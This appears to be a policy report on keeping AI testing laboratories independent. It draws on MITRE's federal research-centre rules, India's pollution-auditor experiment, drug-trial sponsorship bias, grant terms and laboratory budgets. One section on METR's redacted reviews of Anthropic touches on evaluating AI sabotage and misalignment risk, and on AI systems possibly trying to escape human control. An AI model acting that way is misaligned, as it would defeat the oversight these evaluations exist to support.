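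Other duties still apply to the centre. Its staff cannot use a federal supplier's secrets to win state business, and its sponsor can forbid outside work altogether. But the state cannot enforce these duties because it is not a party to the sponsoring agreement, and the centre's obligation to disclose its affairs is to the federal agency. The state also doesn't benefit from MITRE's privileged access. MITRE engineers may have learned a great deal from federal health projects, but they can't bring the records to Worcester.

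The older text of the regulation says it is "not the Government's intent" that a centre should use its privileged access to compete with private firms. A recent rewrite, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025), changes this to "must not", according to a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The older text also allows agencies to apply the ban on competing to the parent, but does not require it. The new text says that the restriction does not apply to the parent's other activities. An agency could presumably still extend the ban to the parent in its own agreement, but the standard wording no longer suggests this option.

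Both versions were in use in 2026. Nearly all federal agencies had adopted the rewrite through temporary departures from the official text, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. The first four formal proposals to make the rewrite permanent, published that June, did not include the part on FFRDCs.

#### Which part of MITRE does state work

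Public documents do not show which part of MITRE works on Massachusetts projects. In 2023 the state gave a marine technology grant to "the MITRE Corporation", the parent, and quoted Doug Robbins of MITRE Labs. Both details suggest that the work is part of the parent's own business, but they don't prove it. A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) can be a unit of its parent rather than a separate company, so MITRE might sign on the centre's behalf. A federal sponsor can also allow its centre to work for a state.

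The safeguards depend on whether one of MITRE's FFRDCs or other MITRE staff do the work. If an FFRDC does it, a federal agency has agreed to the work and can supervise it, but the testers may have seen confidential information about the companies they test. Other MITRE staff may have seen less of that information, but the limits on competition don't apply to them.

A state can deal with most of this in its own agreement, at little cost:

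- MITRE names the unit and the people who will do the work, and supplies any federal approval it needed.
- MITRE lists its other work for the developers whose products it will test, and updates the list every year.
- Nobody at MITRE uses a developer's confidential information to build a competing product or to advise a rival.
- The state has the same right to full disclosure about the project that a federal sponsor would have.

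The same terms would suit any institute or company with several lines of business. When a university holds the grant and MITRE is a partner, as in Worcester, the university needs to put these terms in its agreement with MITRE too.

### The 1996 split

MITRE once moved most of its outside work into a different company. In the mid-1990s, two divisions outside its FFRDCs made up about 11% of its total effort, with customers that included civilian agencies, states and foreign governments. The Defense Department had worried about such work for decades, and a 1976 department report had recommended that MITRE put its non-defence work in a separate organisation.

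MITRE proposed an affiliate to handle its commercial and other non-FFRDC work, but the department rejected it. MITRE's trustees then decided to divide the corporation. The new company got its own board and officers, and neither company could subcontract work to the other. GAO explained that this would stop the new company from sharing employees who did defence work or using what they had learned. The new company took the name Mitretek Systems and later became Noblis. Noblis now has no connection with MITRE, according to a correction to a 2019 Federal News Network article.

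Other operators kept more outside work without splitting. RAND, a policy research institute that also runs FFRDCs, had five divisions for outside work, which accounted for about 32% of its effort. The Defense Department thus did not hold every operator to the same limit. In 1996 it adopted guidelines that let parent organisations accept outside work if the sponsor found that the work was in the national interest, did not harm the FFRDC's work and created no real or apparent conflict of interest. GAO thought the guidelines' effectiveness would depend on how well sponsors carried out their reviews.

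A separate company is the strongest protection against secrets being shared, but it would defeat the purpose of many state projects. Massachusetts wants MITRE involved because of what its staff have learned from federal work, and a company that could not use those staff would have no advantage over other contractors. MITRE has taken on state projects since the split, so the old problem has returned on a smaller scale. A state would do well to ask whether a federal sponsor has reviewed the project.

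### The AI laboratory and two awards

#### AI Assurance and Discovery Lab

MITRE opened its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab at its headquarters in McLean, Virginia, on 25 March 2024. The lab's staff can simulate the setting where an agency will use an AI system, attack the system to find weaknesses, evaluate language models and watch how people work with them. The rooms hold only 50 people, so the lab's main asset is probably its staff.

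According to MITRE (2024), federal agencies could bring systems for testing immediately and private companies could do so "soon". Charles Clancy, then MITRE's chief technology officer, said the laboratory could be a blueprint for a national network. The laboratory's manager, Miles Thompson, was also due to help lead the Worcester team. A funder should ask how much time a manager with two roles can spend on the project.

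MITRE's published AI assurance work includes the test of the cancer microscope and the pilots with NIH. Both give a good idea of its methods. But MITRE chose which cases to publish, so these examples cannot show how often its tests find serious faults or whether developers fix them.

#### The marine technology grant

In June 2023 Massachusetts gave MITRE $2,052,767 for a two-year marine technology project. The money came from the programme that later funded the Worcester laboratory, and the grant was almost four times as large as the laboratory's. At the programme's minimum match of 25%, other parties would have had to contribute about $513,000, but the state did not mention a match in its announcement.

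The project resembles an AI testing facility in several ways. MITRE was to equip a laboratory on its Bedford campus with an underwater vehicle, a camera system for tracking it and other test equipment. The laboratory would be open to start-ups, established companies and researchers. MITRE would also create a network for sharing live marine data with research centres across the country, and run projects in which students build underwater vehicles. The Massachusetts Executive Office of Economic Development's *Healey-Driscoll Administration Awards $2M to MITRE to Boost BlueTech Innovation* (2023) sets out these promises.

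The two years ended in about June 2025, so a state considering another award to MITRE can ask how many outside companies have used the laboratory, how many partners share live data and who pays for repairs. MITRE's regular reports to MassTech should contain at least some of the answers. A working underwater vehicle would be evidence that MITRE can deliver equipment on a state grant, but not that it can run an impartial AI test.

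#### NIST's two AI centres

In December 2025 NIST awarded MITRE $20 million for two centres, one applying AI to manufacturing productivity and the other to protecting water, electricity and other essential services from cyberattacks. By comparison, MITRE's cybersecurity centre for NIST carried out $23.6 million of research and development in all of 2024. In its announcement, NIST did not mention a competition or say whether the work would belong to that centre.

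NIST expects the two centres to promote the development and adoption of AI tools and to develop ways of evaluating them. Combining these roles helps because the people who build a tool know where it is likely to break, but it also gives the evaluators a reason to want the tool to succeed. A funder copying this arrangement should have a different team, and preferably a different organisation, decide whether a tool has passed.

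Brian Abe, who manages MITRE's national cybersecurity division, said in CyberScoop's *NIST, MITRE announce $20 million research effort on AI cybersecurity* that the goal was to make an exponential impact within three years. He gave no baseline or unit there, so nobody could say in 2028 whether MITRE had succeeded. NIST could choose measures that a factory or a water company would recognise, such as hours of lost production or the time taken to detect an intrusion. One year is too soon to expect results on these measures, but the starting figures could already have been recorded.

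Gary Barlet, of the cybersecurity company Illumio, warned in the same article that technologists often build such centres for other technologists and leave out the people who run power grids and water systems. A health laboratory runs the same risk if nurses and patients have no say in what it tests.

### The dispute over uncompeted work

Federal law lets agencies give work to federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) without inviting other bids. The Professional Services Council, which represents companies that sell professional and technical services to the government, has objected to this since at least the 1990s. It says agencies use the centres for work that companies could do as well or better, partly to avoid the trouble of holding a competition.

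In June 2019 the council wrote to senators asking them to cut the amount of staff time that the Defense Department could buy from its centres. It complained of "sole-source, non-competitive contracts" and said that FFRDC staff cost much more than company staff, but did not name MITRE. The council's members would win much of the work if Congress agreed, but some of the department's own advisers have made similar points. In 1997 the Defense Science Board found no justification for the lack of competition in much of the centres' work. In 2016 the Defense Business Board said that companies could by then provide most of the technical services once available only from an FFRDC, though there were often still sound reasons to use the centres, such as avoiding conflicts of interest.

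The department's inspector general found some support for the complaint about convenience. In the survey of 229 projects, about 30% of the officials who had requested the work said ease and speed had influenced them. The department denied that convenience was a motive. Its research director called the auditors' standards extreme and unreasonable, and said that familiarity with the sponsor's needs and a quick response were central reasons for having FFRDCs. GAO thought the question was hard to settle because every agency wants objective advice, and it is difficult to prove that a particular task needs the special objectivity an FFRDC is supposed to provide.

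The council has directed much of its criticism at systems engineering, where it says companies are at least as capable. MITRE runs four of the country's five systems engineering FFRDCs, so the criticism applies to it more than to anyone else. On testing, the council has conceded that FFRDCs have specialised facilities that private contractors lack. This advantage matters less for AI than for radar or nuclear materials, because a commercial tester can rent processors and a room.

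#### John Weiler's allegations

In July 2019, John Weiler, chief executive of the IT Acquisition Advisory Council, told Federal News Network that MITRE was the worst offender in blurring the line between advising the government and selling services to it. He alleged that MITRE had several times done the research for a project and then won the contract to carry it out.

Weiler's most detailed example was the military's Distributed Common Ground System, which gathers and analyses intelligence. According to Weiler, MITRE supported the engineering of the system and the offices that supervised it. MITRE also wrote a study concluding that no commercial product could meet the Army's need. Weiler said a lawsuit by the software company Palantir had proved that such products existed. Weiler also mentioned a mobile security programme and work for the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency.

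A MITRE spokeswoman replied that the Defense Department assigned its work through a strong governance process, and that GAO had reviewed it favourably. She said MITRE constantly tried to keep its work within the federal rules and the purpose of each centre.

In Weiler's main example, as reported, MITRE advised both the engineers and their supervisors. That could be a serious conflict, but the article does not identify a contract that MITRE won to build the system, so the example doesn't establish the broader charge. GAO's next review, in December 2019, found that the conflict-of-interest policies at the department's five study and analysis centres met federal rules, but MITRE's defence centre is of a different type and was not one of the five.

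The operator of a testing facility could easily have the same conflict. An institute might advise a hospital group to buy triage software, test the candidates and then take a contract to install the winner. At each later step it would have a reason to defend its earlier advice. The simplest remedy is to bar the operator from doing more than one of these jobs for the same product.

#### What competition costs

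Competition does not guarantee a better operator. The US Department of Energy used to renew most of its laboratory contracts automatically, but began to hold competitions after pressure from Congress. It estimated in 2009 that each competition took about 18 months and cost a bidder $3 million to $5 million. The department also said that in most cases the new contractors had not performed better overall than the old ones.

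Those were contracts to run large national laboratories. For a grant of a few hundred thousand dollars, a state could ask three or four organisations for short proposals and a price for the same sample test. This would take a few weeks and would at least show whether the favoured operator had a rival.

### Fees and trustees

FFRDCs receive a management fee on top of their costs, much as a company earns a profit. In fiscal year 1994, the Army and Air Force together paid MITRE $17.8 million in fees. The money was for equipment, working capital and necessary expenses that the government would not otherwise reimburse, but MITRE decided how to spend it.

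Defense Department auditors reviewed how MITRE spent its 1993 fees, which came from public money, and considered only 11% of the spending "ordinary and necessary". GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1995) lists some of the rest, including $37,719 for a holiday party for 342 guests and $5,547 for a security system at the home of MITRE's president. These sums were tiny compared with MITRE's contracts.

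The Defense Department replied that neither MITRE nor the armed services had broken the rules in force at the time. MITRE said that companies had similar expenses and that it needed to offer comparable benefits to attract good staff. It had already dropped the executives' party, and it agreed that the government should specify what fees could cover. The department later issued clearer guidance, and GAO marked all three of its recommendations as implemented. Fees had already fallen from about 4.5% of estimated costs at both the Air Force and the Army in 1994 to 0.9% and 2.3% respectively in 1995. Much of that fall came from reclassifying MITRE's independent research as overhead, which auditors could examine more routinely.

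The government had caused part of the problem by paying late. Work on an Army contract began two months before the Army released any money for it. At one point in 1994 MITRE had $85.6 million of costs that it could not yet bill. It paid $866,000 in interest that year and covered it from its fees. If a state pays in arrears, as Massachusetts does, a large institute may recover its borrowing costs through some other charge. The state should ask for a budget that shows any fee and interest separately.

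GAO also examined the boards of all the organisations that ran the Defense Department's FFRDCs, including MITRE. In 1993 their 141 trustees had ties to 447 private firms, and 51 of those ties were to firms among the department's 100 largest contractors. Congress had by then barred trustees from also sitting on a defence contractor's board unless the FFRDC had an approved conflict-of-interest policy. Every operator had such a policy, and all the trustees had disclosed their ties. But at nine of the ten centres the inspector general examined, the contracting officer did not personally know what the trustees had disclosed.

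The department regarded the risk as low and left each sponsor to design its own controls, which varied. The CNA Corporation, which runs the Navy's analysis centre, required a yearly conflict-of-interest statement from every employee. MITRE's agreement with the department contained a promise to avoid conflicts but did not include CNA's additional controls.

MITRE still appoints trustees with industry ties. In September 2026 it appointed Jonathan Moneymaker, a former chief executive of the defence technology company BlueHalo who had also managed Boeing's intelligence systems group (Jamison, 2026, *Jonathan Moneymaker Joins MITRE Board of Trustees*). Such people know the field, and a past job is not evidence of bias. For a health AI laboratory, the more important ties would be to companies that make medical software or invest in it. A state can ask for a list of those ties, but it must also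 give the list to whoever approves which products the laboratory tests.

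## Keeping test results independent of those who pay

Even with good staff and strict rules, an operator can depend on people who want a particular result. Developers pay testing fees, companies provide matching money, and the operator may hope for more from both. The grant-maker can limit these payers' influence through the grant agreement. Evidence about which limits are effective comes mainly from other fields, especially from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

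### How money can bend a result

A company that sells heart-monitoring software can get a flattering result without anyone lying. It can ask several laboratories how they would run the test and hire the most lenient. It can also influence the test, for example by supplying recordings from new machines when many hospitals still use old ones. The reported figures would be correct, but a hospital with old machines could not rely on them.

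The laboratory may also hope for repeat business. If it makes $10,000 on each test and expects to test the company's next four versions, a harsh first report could cost it $40,000. Owning shares in the company can create a much larger conflict. A university that owns 5% of a start-up valued at $20 million would gain $500,000 on paper if a good report raised the valuation by half.

A company that chooses which test results to publish can create a misleading record even if every test is honest. Suppose a poor product has a 20% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the company pays for three independent tests, the chance of at least one pass is 49% (1 − 0.8³). If the product passes one, the company can publish that result and keep the failures private.

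A laboratory that has advised on a product also has a reason to pass it, and the federal rules on such conflicts of interest may not cover a state project.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution and reports to both the factory and the state regulator. The system had good safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for a false report and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

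Everyone involved thought the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. For two years, 233 factories chosen at random used the new system and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

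1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditors, so they no longer depended on the factory for their fee. In the first year the fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges were not allowed to audit these factories themselves, so they were not competing with the auditors.
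4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that only 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had reported readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, at 73% of the factories, while the colleges found readings in that range at 19%.

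Across all the pollutants, 29% of audit readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new system cut such false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more honestly under the new one. This is good evidence that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

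Average pollution was also lower under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few factories with extreme readings account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped those readings, the difference was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The improvement came mostly from less water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator's habits probably explain this, since factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was slightly over.

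Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They introduced most of the four changes together, so they could not separate their effects. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped by itself. They argue that the changes also support each other. Without rechecks, for example, a factory could still bribe the auditor it was assigned.

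Even with a recheck rate of 20%, an auditor who keeps falsifying readings is unlikely to evade rechecks for long. A single false reading has an 80% chance of escaping a recheck. If each reading faces the same independent risk, the chance that ten false readings all escape is only 11% (0.8¹⁰).

### Sponsors and drug trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. It covered 75 papers, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*.

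In the Cochrane review, manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies favoured the product, about 64% of the manufacturers' studies would. The conclusions in manufacturers' studies were also less likely to match the results (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98), but only six papers had examined this.

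These comparisons are weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial because nobody assigned sponsors at random, and manufacturers may pay for trials of products that are more likely to work. The review also shows how often results favoured the sponsor, not how far they exaggerated a product's benefit. Nineteen papers had looked at the size of the benefit, but their data differed too much to combine.

Even so, the standard checks for bias in a study's methods did not explain the difference. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can affect a study, including choosing the question, reporting results selectively and wording the conclusions favourably. A study can pass a check of its methods even if its question suits the sponsor.

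### From factories and drugs to AI

The same conflict arises in AI testing when a developer chooses the tester, pays the fee and receives the report. But Gujarat's 29% rate of false results may not apply to AI testing, because auditors there charged less than an honest audit cost and the regulator barely read their reports. A medical school has more to lose from a scandal than those auditors did. Nobody appears to have rechecked a large sample of commercial AI tests, so the rate of false results among them is unknown.

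Rechecking should be easier for some AI products than for factories. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a laboratory can keep the exact version of a product and run it again on the same records. If the second tester uses different patients, the results will differ by chance. If the true error rate is 10%, two tests on 400 patients each could differ by four percentage points, so the funder should decide how large a difference to accept before accusing anyone. Tests that depend on volunteers or on a tester's skill at attacking a system are harder to repeat.

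Random assignment requires more than one tester to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, while Massachusetts has funded a single health AI laboratory. A state with one funded laboratory could still pay a laboratory elsewhere to repeat one test in five. If each repeat costs $20,000, this adds an average of $4,000 per test.

AI testing is also usually voluntary. Gujarat could close a factory that did not submit an audit, yet about 30% of the factories in the trial submitted nothing in a given year. A developer with a weak product can avoid a strict laboratory, whose honest reports would then cover mostly good products. Hospitals can reduce this problem by refusing to buy products without an independent report. They can also give developers a reason to fix faults, as the regulator did for Gujarat's dirtiest factories.

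### Terms for the grant agreement

If a programme has no rules on independence, as in Worcester, the funder has to put them in the grant agreement. A lawyer would have to adapt the wording below.

| Term | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Assigning tests | People with no stake in the product approve a written test plan before testing starts. If several laboratories are qualified, the funder chooses one at random. |
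| Fees | Developers pay a published flat fee into a separate fund. The fund pays the laboratory for a completed test, whatever the result. |
| Publication | The laboratory publishes its findings 90 days after sending the developer a draft. The developer may point out errors and request the removal of trade secrets, but may not block publication. |
| Funders | Every test report lists the laboratory's funders and what each one gave, including equipment, computing credits and staff time. |
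| Shares | The operator and the people working on a test hold no financial interest in the developer or its direct competitors. |
| Advice | An organisation that advised on a product does not test it for the next two years. |
| Data and tools | The laboratory keeps test data private and records who has seen them. If the operator changes, the new one can use the data and tools. |
| Public records | The agreement lists the documents that the operator must send to the funder, and says which of them the public can see. |

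#### Assigning tests and paying fees

If the funder assigns the tests to laboratories, developers can't choose a lenient one. A fixed test plan also stops them from changing the measure of success after seeing the results. The laboratory should still be able to add a test when it finds something unexpected, as long as it labels the addition in the report.

Assigning testers to developers has drawbacks because each new tester has to learn how the product works, and more people see the developer's secrets. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client takes a lot of work. A funder could assign a laboratory to a developer for three years and then replace it with another.

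A separate fund prevents a developer from withholding payment after a bad result, but somebody has to run it and set the fee. The fee must be high enough to discourage careless work and low enough for small companies to afford. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money for the fund themselves, but a permanent scheme would need developers' fees, a levy or public money.

#### The right to publish

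A laboratory's right to publish stops a developer from suppressing a bad result. A three-month delay before publication gives the developer time to correct the laboratory's mistakes and repair the product. It also leaves hospitals using a faulty product in the meantime, so the laboratory should be free to warn them at once about a serious danger to patients. If attackers could exploit a fault, it may be safer to wait longer before publishing the details.

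Developers have a fair claim to protect their source code, training methods and plans for unreleased products. A small company may have little else of value. But the error rate for each group of patients, the number of patients and the version tested reveal almost nothing about how the software works. The agreement should require the laboratory to always publish these facts. An outside arbitrator could settle disputes about other information.

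Some developers will refuse these terms. A funder could let them buy private tests at full cost but ban them from quoting the results in advertising. Otherwise, public money would help pay for the selective reporting that the publication rule is meant to prevent.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, showed in November 2026 how much a right to publish depends on what the developer is allowed to remove. It had studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

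METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, but that METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing information. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the removals as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

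METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning because some details were redacted. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes METR's warning that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and other laboratories could learn from them how to go faster.

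That is a reasonable concern, because competitors would copy a method that doubled their speed. But the terms let Anthropic alone decide what to remove, which is a weakness. A funder could instead have someone with no stake in the company review each removal. METR did something similar for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), for which it saw the full report and examined the redactions in the public version.

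METR's access still let it tell the public about a difference between the public and private versions of an Anthropic report. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought a higher figure was plausible.

The right to remove evidence also did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion.

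Stronger contractual rights did not lead to fuller publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they had seen only the company's internal risk report, while the November team had seen much more sensitive data. Evaluators with deeper access often have more that they can't publish, so the two sides should agree before the work starts on a minimum set of facts for the public report.

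METR's short statements about redactions are also worth copying. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A health laboratory could include a similar sentence in every report at no cost.

#### Recent proposals for AI evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) calls for evaluators with expertise and independence, and rules out those that hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic argues that publishing some evidence would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators should see it in private and publish their reasoned conclusions.

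A month earlier, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued for publishing the evidence itself. Cotra argues that the science is too young for ordinary auditing because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An evaluator's verdict therefore depends heavily on judgement that nobody else can examine.

Cotra is right about tests like Gujarat's, where auditors compared their readings with a legal limit and a college with the same instruments could check them. A funder can accept a short report when the method is this settled and someone rechecks a sample. When the result depends on the evaluator's judgement, the funder should insist on more of the evidence, even though developers will find this harder to accept.

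Anthropic's criteria are a good minimum, but an evaluator can also depend on a developer for access. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could easily do without free use of one company's models. But it still could not study Anthropic's internal data without the company's permission, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. A state can reduce this dependence by requiring developers that enter its testing programme to provide access to the product for a fixed period.

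### Funders, shares and advice

If a report names the laboratory's funders, readers can judge whether to trust it. The list should include gifts other than money. METR, for example, discloses on its website that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic have given it access and tokens. Disclosure is easy, though a few donors may prefer to stay anonymous. It does not remove the bias, so it cannot replace the other terms.

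A ban on testers holding shares in the companies whose products they test removes their direct gain from a good report. The ban should include options, royalties and close relatives' holdings, or people can easily avoid it. It should also cover the operator's partners. An investment firm that works with a laboratory, as Red Cell does with UMass Chan, should have no say in tests of products it has invested in.

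The ban will affect universities the most, because they often own part of the companies their professors start. They would have to sell those shares or send the companies' products elsewhere for testing. The ban also makes hiring harder, since many people with the right skills have worked for a developer and been paid partly in shares. A funder could let new staff keep their shares for a year if they take no part in any test involving that company or its rivals.

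Separating advice from testing is more expensive because a second organisation has to study the product from the beginning. The person who found a fault also often knows best how to fix it. A sensible compromise is to let the tester describe the fault and the conditions that cause it, but not design the repair. If the tester does design the repair, another laboratory should test the next version. Gujarat's rules combined the two jobs by requiring auditors to recommend pollution controls to the same factories they measured.

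### Data, tools and public records

Whoever owns the test data can put pressure on the laboratory. A company that lent the data might withdraw them after a bad result, or use its own copy to tune the next version of its product. An operator that owns the data and tools could take them when the grant ends, and the state would have to pay for the same dataset again. The funding agreement should give the funder or a later operator a lasting right to use both.

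Hospitals may be unable to grant such a right over patient records, because privacy law or the patients' consent may limit who can hold them. An operator has less reason to build good tools if it must hand them over. It could instead keep ownership of the tools and give the funder a permanent licence, which would preserve most of its incentive. The laboratory should keep the tested version of each product and its raw output for several years, so that others can check the result.

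If public-records law covers the operator, people outside the programme can find out how it used public money. If the operator is exempt, the funder can require copies of its reports, which the public can then request from the funder. However, a request might expose a developer's secrets or the private test questions. The operator should therefore send the state its findings and accounts, and keep code and test data in its own secure systems. A public university acting as operator still needs legal advice, because the records law may also apply to material it keeps in its own systems.

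#### Industry's role in the Massachusetts applications

The programme that funded the Worcester laboratory gave companies an early opportunity to influence it. MassTech scored applicants on how far industry was helping "both to define and to execute" the project, and the full application had to name the firms committed to it and their representatives. This is a good way to avoid building a training centre or shared workshop that nobody wants, but for a testing laboratory it could reward an applicant for letting developers design the tests for their own systems.

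Applications were also open to public-records requests, which provided some protection. A journalist or rival company could request the Worcester application and see which firms helped plan the laboratory. But this gave companies a reason to make their suggestions by telephone and keep them out of the application. A careful applicant might also leave out details of the test data, because developers could request them.

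An applicant could ask MassTech to keep specific material confidential. The applicant had to submit the request at least 14 business days before the application, identify the exact material and explain which legal exemption applied. MassTech's general counsel then had ten business days to decide, which could leave the applicant four business days to revise the application. Material approved as confidential could appear only in a paper copy.

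MassTech could keep both rules for testing facilities if it defined industry's role more narrowly. Companies can advise on which products need testing, what file formats they use and how quickly they need results. They should not choose the private test data, set the pass mark or decide what the laboratory publishes. The application should describe this division, so that anyone who requests the application can see what the companies were allowed to influence.

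Laboratories that wanted terms protecting their independence also had to ask for them in the application. MassTech required applicants to list any changes they wanted to its standard grant agreement, and treated silence as acceptance. A laboratory that asked for a right to publish only after winning the grant could no longer reopen the standard terms.

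## Paying the running costs after the grant

The Worcester grant could pay for assets but not for operating staff, so the laboratory needed another source of income from its first day. Mass Tech Collaborative also warned applicants that it was unlikely to award grants that replaced other funding for long-standing work. A laboratory that ran short of money a few years later could not count on a second grant from the same programme.

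Every test takes staff time to get the software running, pick suitable patient records, look through the errors and discuss the worst ones with a clinician. Tests also go out of date because hospitals buy new machines and treat different patients, which gradually makes old records a poor guide to how a product will perform. The products often change faster than the records do. If a company updates its software every three months, a hospital that buys it in June because of a January report is relying on results for an older version. Keeping the report current could take four tests a year, which would be an expense for the developer and income for the laboratory.

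### A hypothetical budget for a small laboratory

Suppose a laboratory employs a manager and three technical staff, who prepare data and run tests. A university provides the rooms free, and a capital grant has already paid for $500,000 of equipment and software. These figures are hypothetical; the Worcester laboratory's are not public.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts average pay in the Boston area in May 2025 at $88.02 an hour for managers and $65.47 for people in computer and mathematical jobs. Over a standard year of 2,080 paid hours, that comes to about $183,000 and $136,000. Worcester is just outside the area these figures cover, and pay there may be a little lower.

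The employer also pays for benefits such as insurance and pensions. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), wages make up 68.5% of the cost of employing a full-time worker in private industry, and paid leave makes up another 8.1%. An annual salary includes both, or about 76.6% of the total, so dividing each salary by 0.766 gives a full cost of $239,000 for the manager and $178,000 for each of the others. A public medical school would probably pay more, because benefits account for 38.8% of employment costs in state and local government, compared with 30.0% in private industry.

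| Item | Cost per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One manager | $239,000 | Published pay and benefits |
| Three technical staff | $533,000 | Published pay and benefits |
| Computing | $40,000 | Assumption |
| New test data, cleaning and permissions | $60,000 | Assumption |
| Maintenance and software licences | $50,000 | Assumed to be 10% of the value of the assets |
| Insurance, legal advice and accounts | $28,000 | Assumption, set to give a round total |
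| **Total fixed cost** | **$950,000** | |

Each year, the laboratory would have to raise more for running costs than the Worcester grant and its match combined. Salaries and benefits account for 81% of these costs, so cheaper computing would hardly reduce them. Hiring staff at the national median wage for data scientists, $112,590 in May 2024 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, would save about $92,000 a year.

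Each test also has costs of its own. Assume that it takes 40 hours of clinicians' time at $150 an hour, plus $4,000 for the legal agreement and any software written for that product. The extra cost is then $10,000 per test. If F is the fixed cost, n the number of tests in a year and c the extra cost of each, the fee that covers everything is:

Fee = F ÷ n + c

The last column of the next table assumes that each technical employee works 1,700 hours a year, excluding leave and training, and spends a quarter of those hours updating tests and data.

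| Tests per year | Share of fixed cost | Extra cost | Fee needed | Technical staff hours per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $95,000 | $10,000 | $105,000 | 383 |
| 20 | $47,500 | $10,000 | $57,500 | 191 |
| 40 | $23,750 | $10,000 | $33,750 | 96 |

The fee at 40 tests is attractive but may not be realistic. Ninety-six hours is about two and a half weeks of one person's time. That might be enough to ask a chatbot a fixed set of questions, but not to build a new collection of heart tracings. If 40 tests needed two more technical staff, the fixed cost would rise to about $1.31 million and the fee to $42,600.

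The laboratory also has to set its fee before it knows how many customers will come. If it charges $57,500 per test, expecting 20 tests, and gets 12, it loses $380,000 that year. Raising the fee to make up the loss could drive away more customers. Demand could well be weak, since health systems' doubts helped end the plan for a national network of such laboratories.

Even a laboratory that runs its 20 tests a year saves nothing for new equipment. If the $500,000 of assets last five years, replacing them costs $100,000 a year, or another $5,000 per test. Without that money, the laboratory will need another capital grant when the first servers fail.

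### Where the money can come from

The next table applies six sources of income to the same laboratory, assuming 20 tests a year. The size of each contribution is hypothetical.

| Source | What a developer pays per test | Access for small firms | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees at cost | $57,500 | Poor, unless larger firms pay more | Depends on repeat customers |
| Fees with a 10% margin | $63,250 | Slightly worse | The laboratory also profits from each customer |
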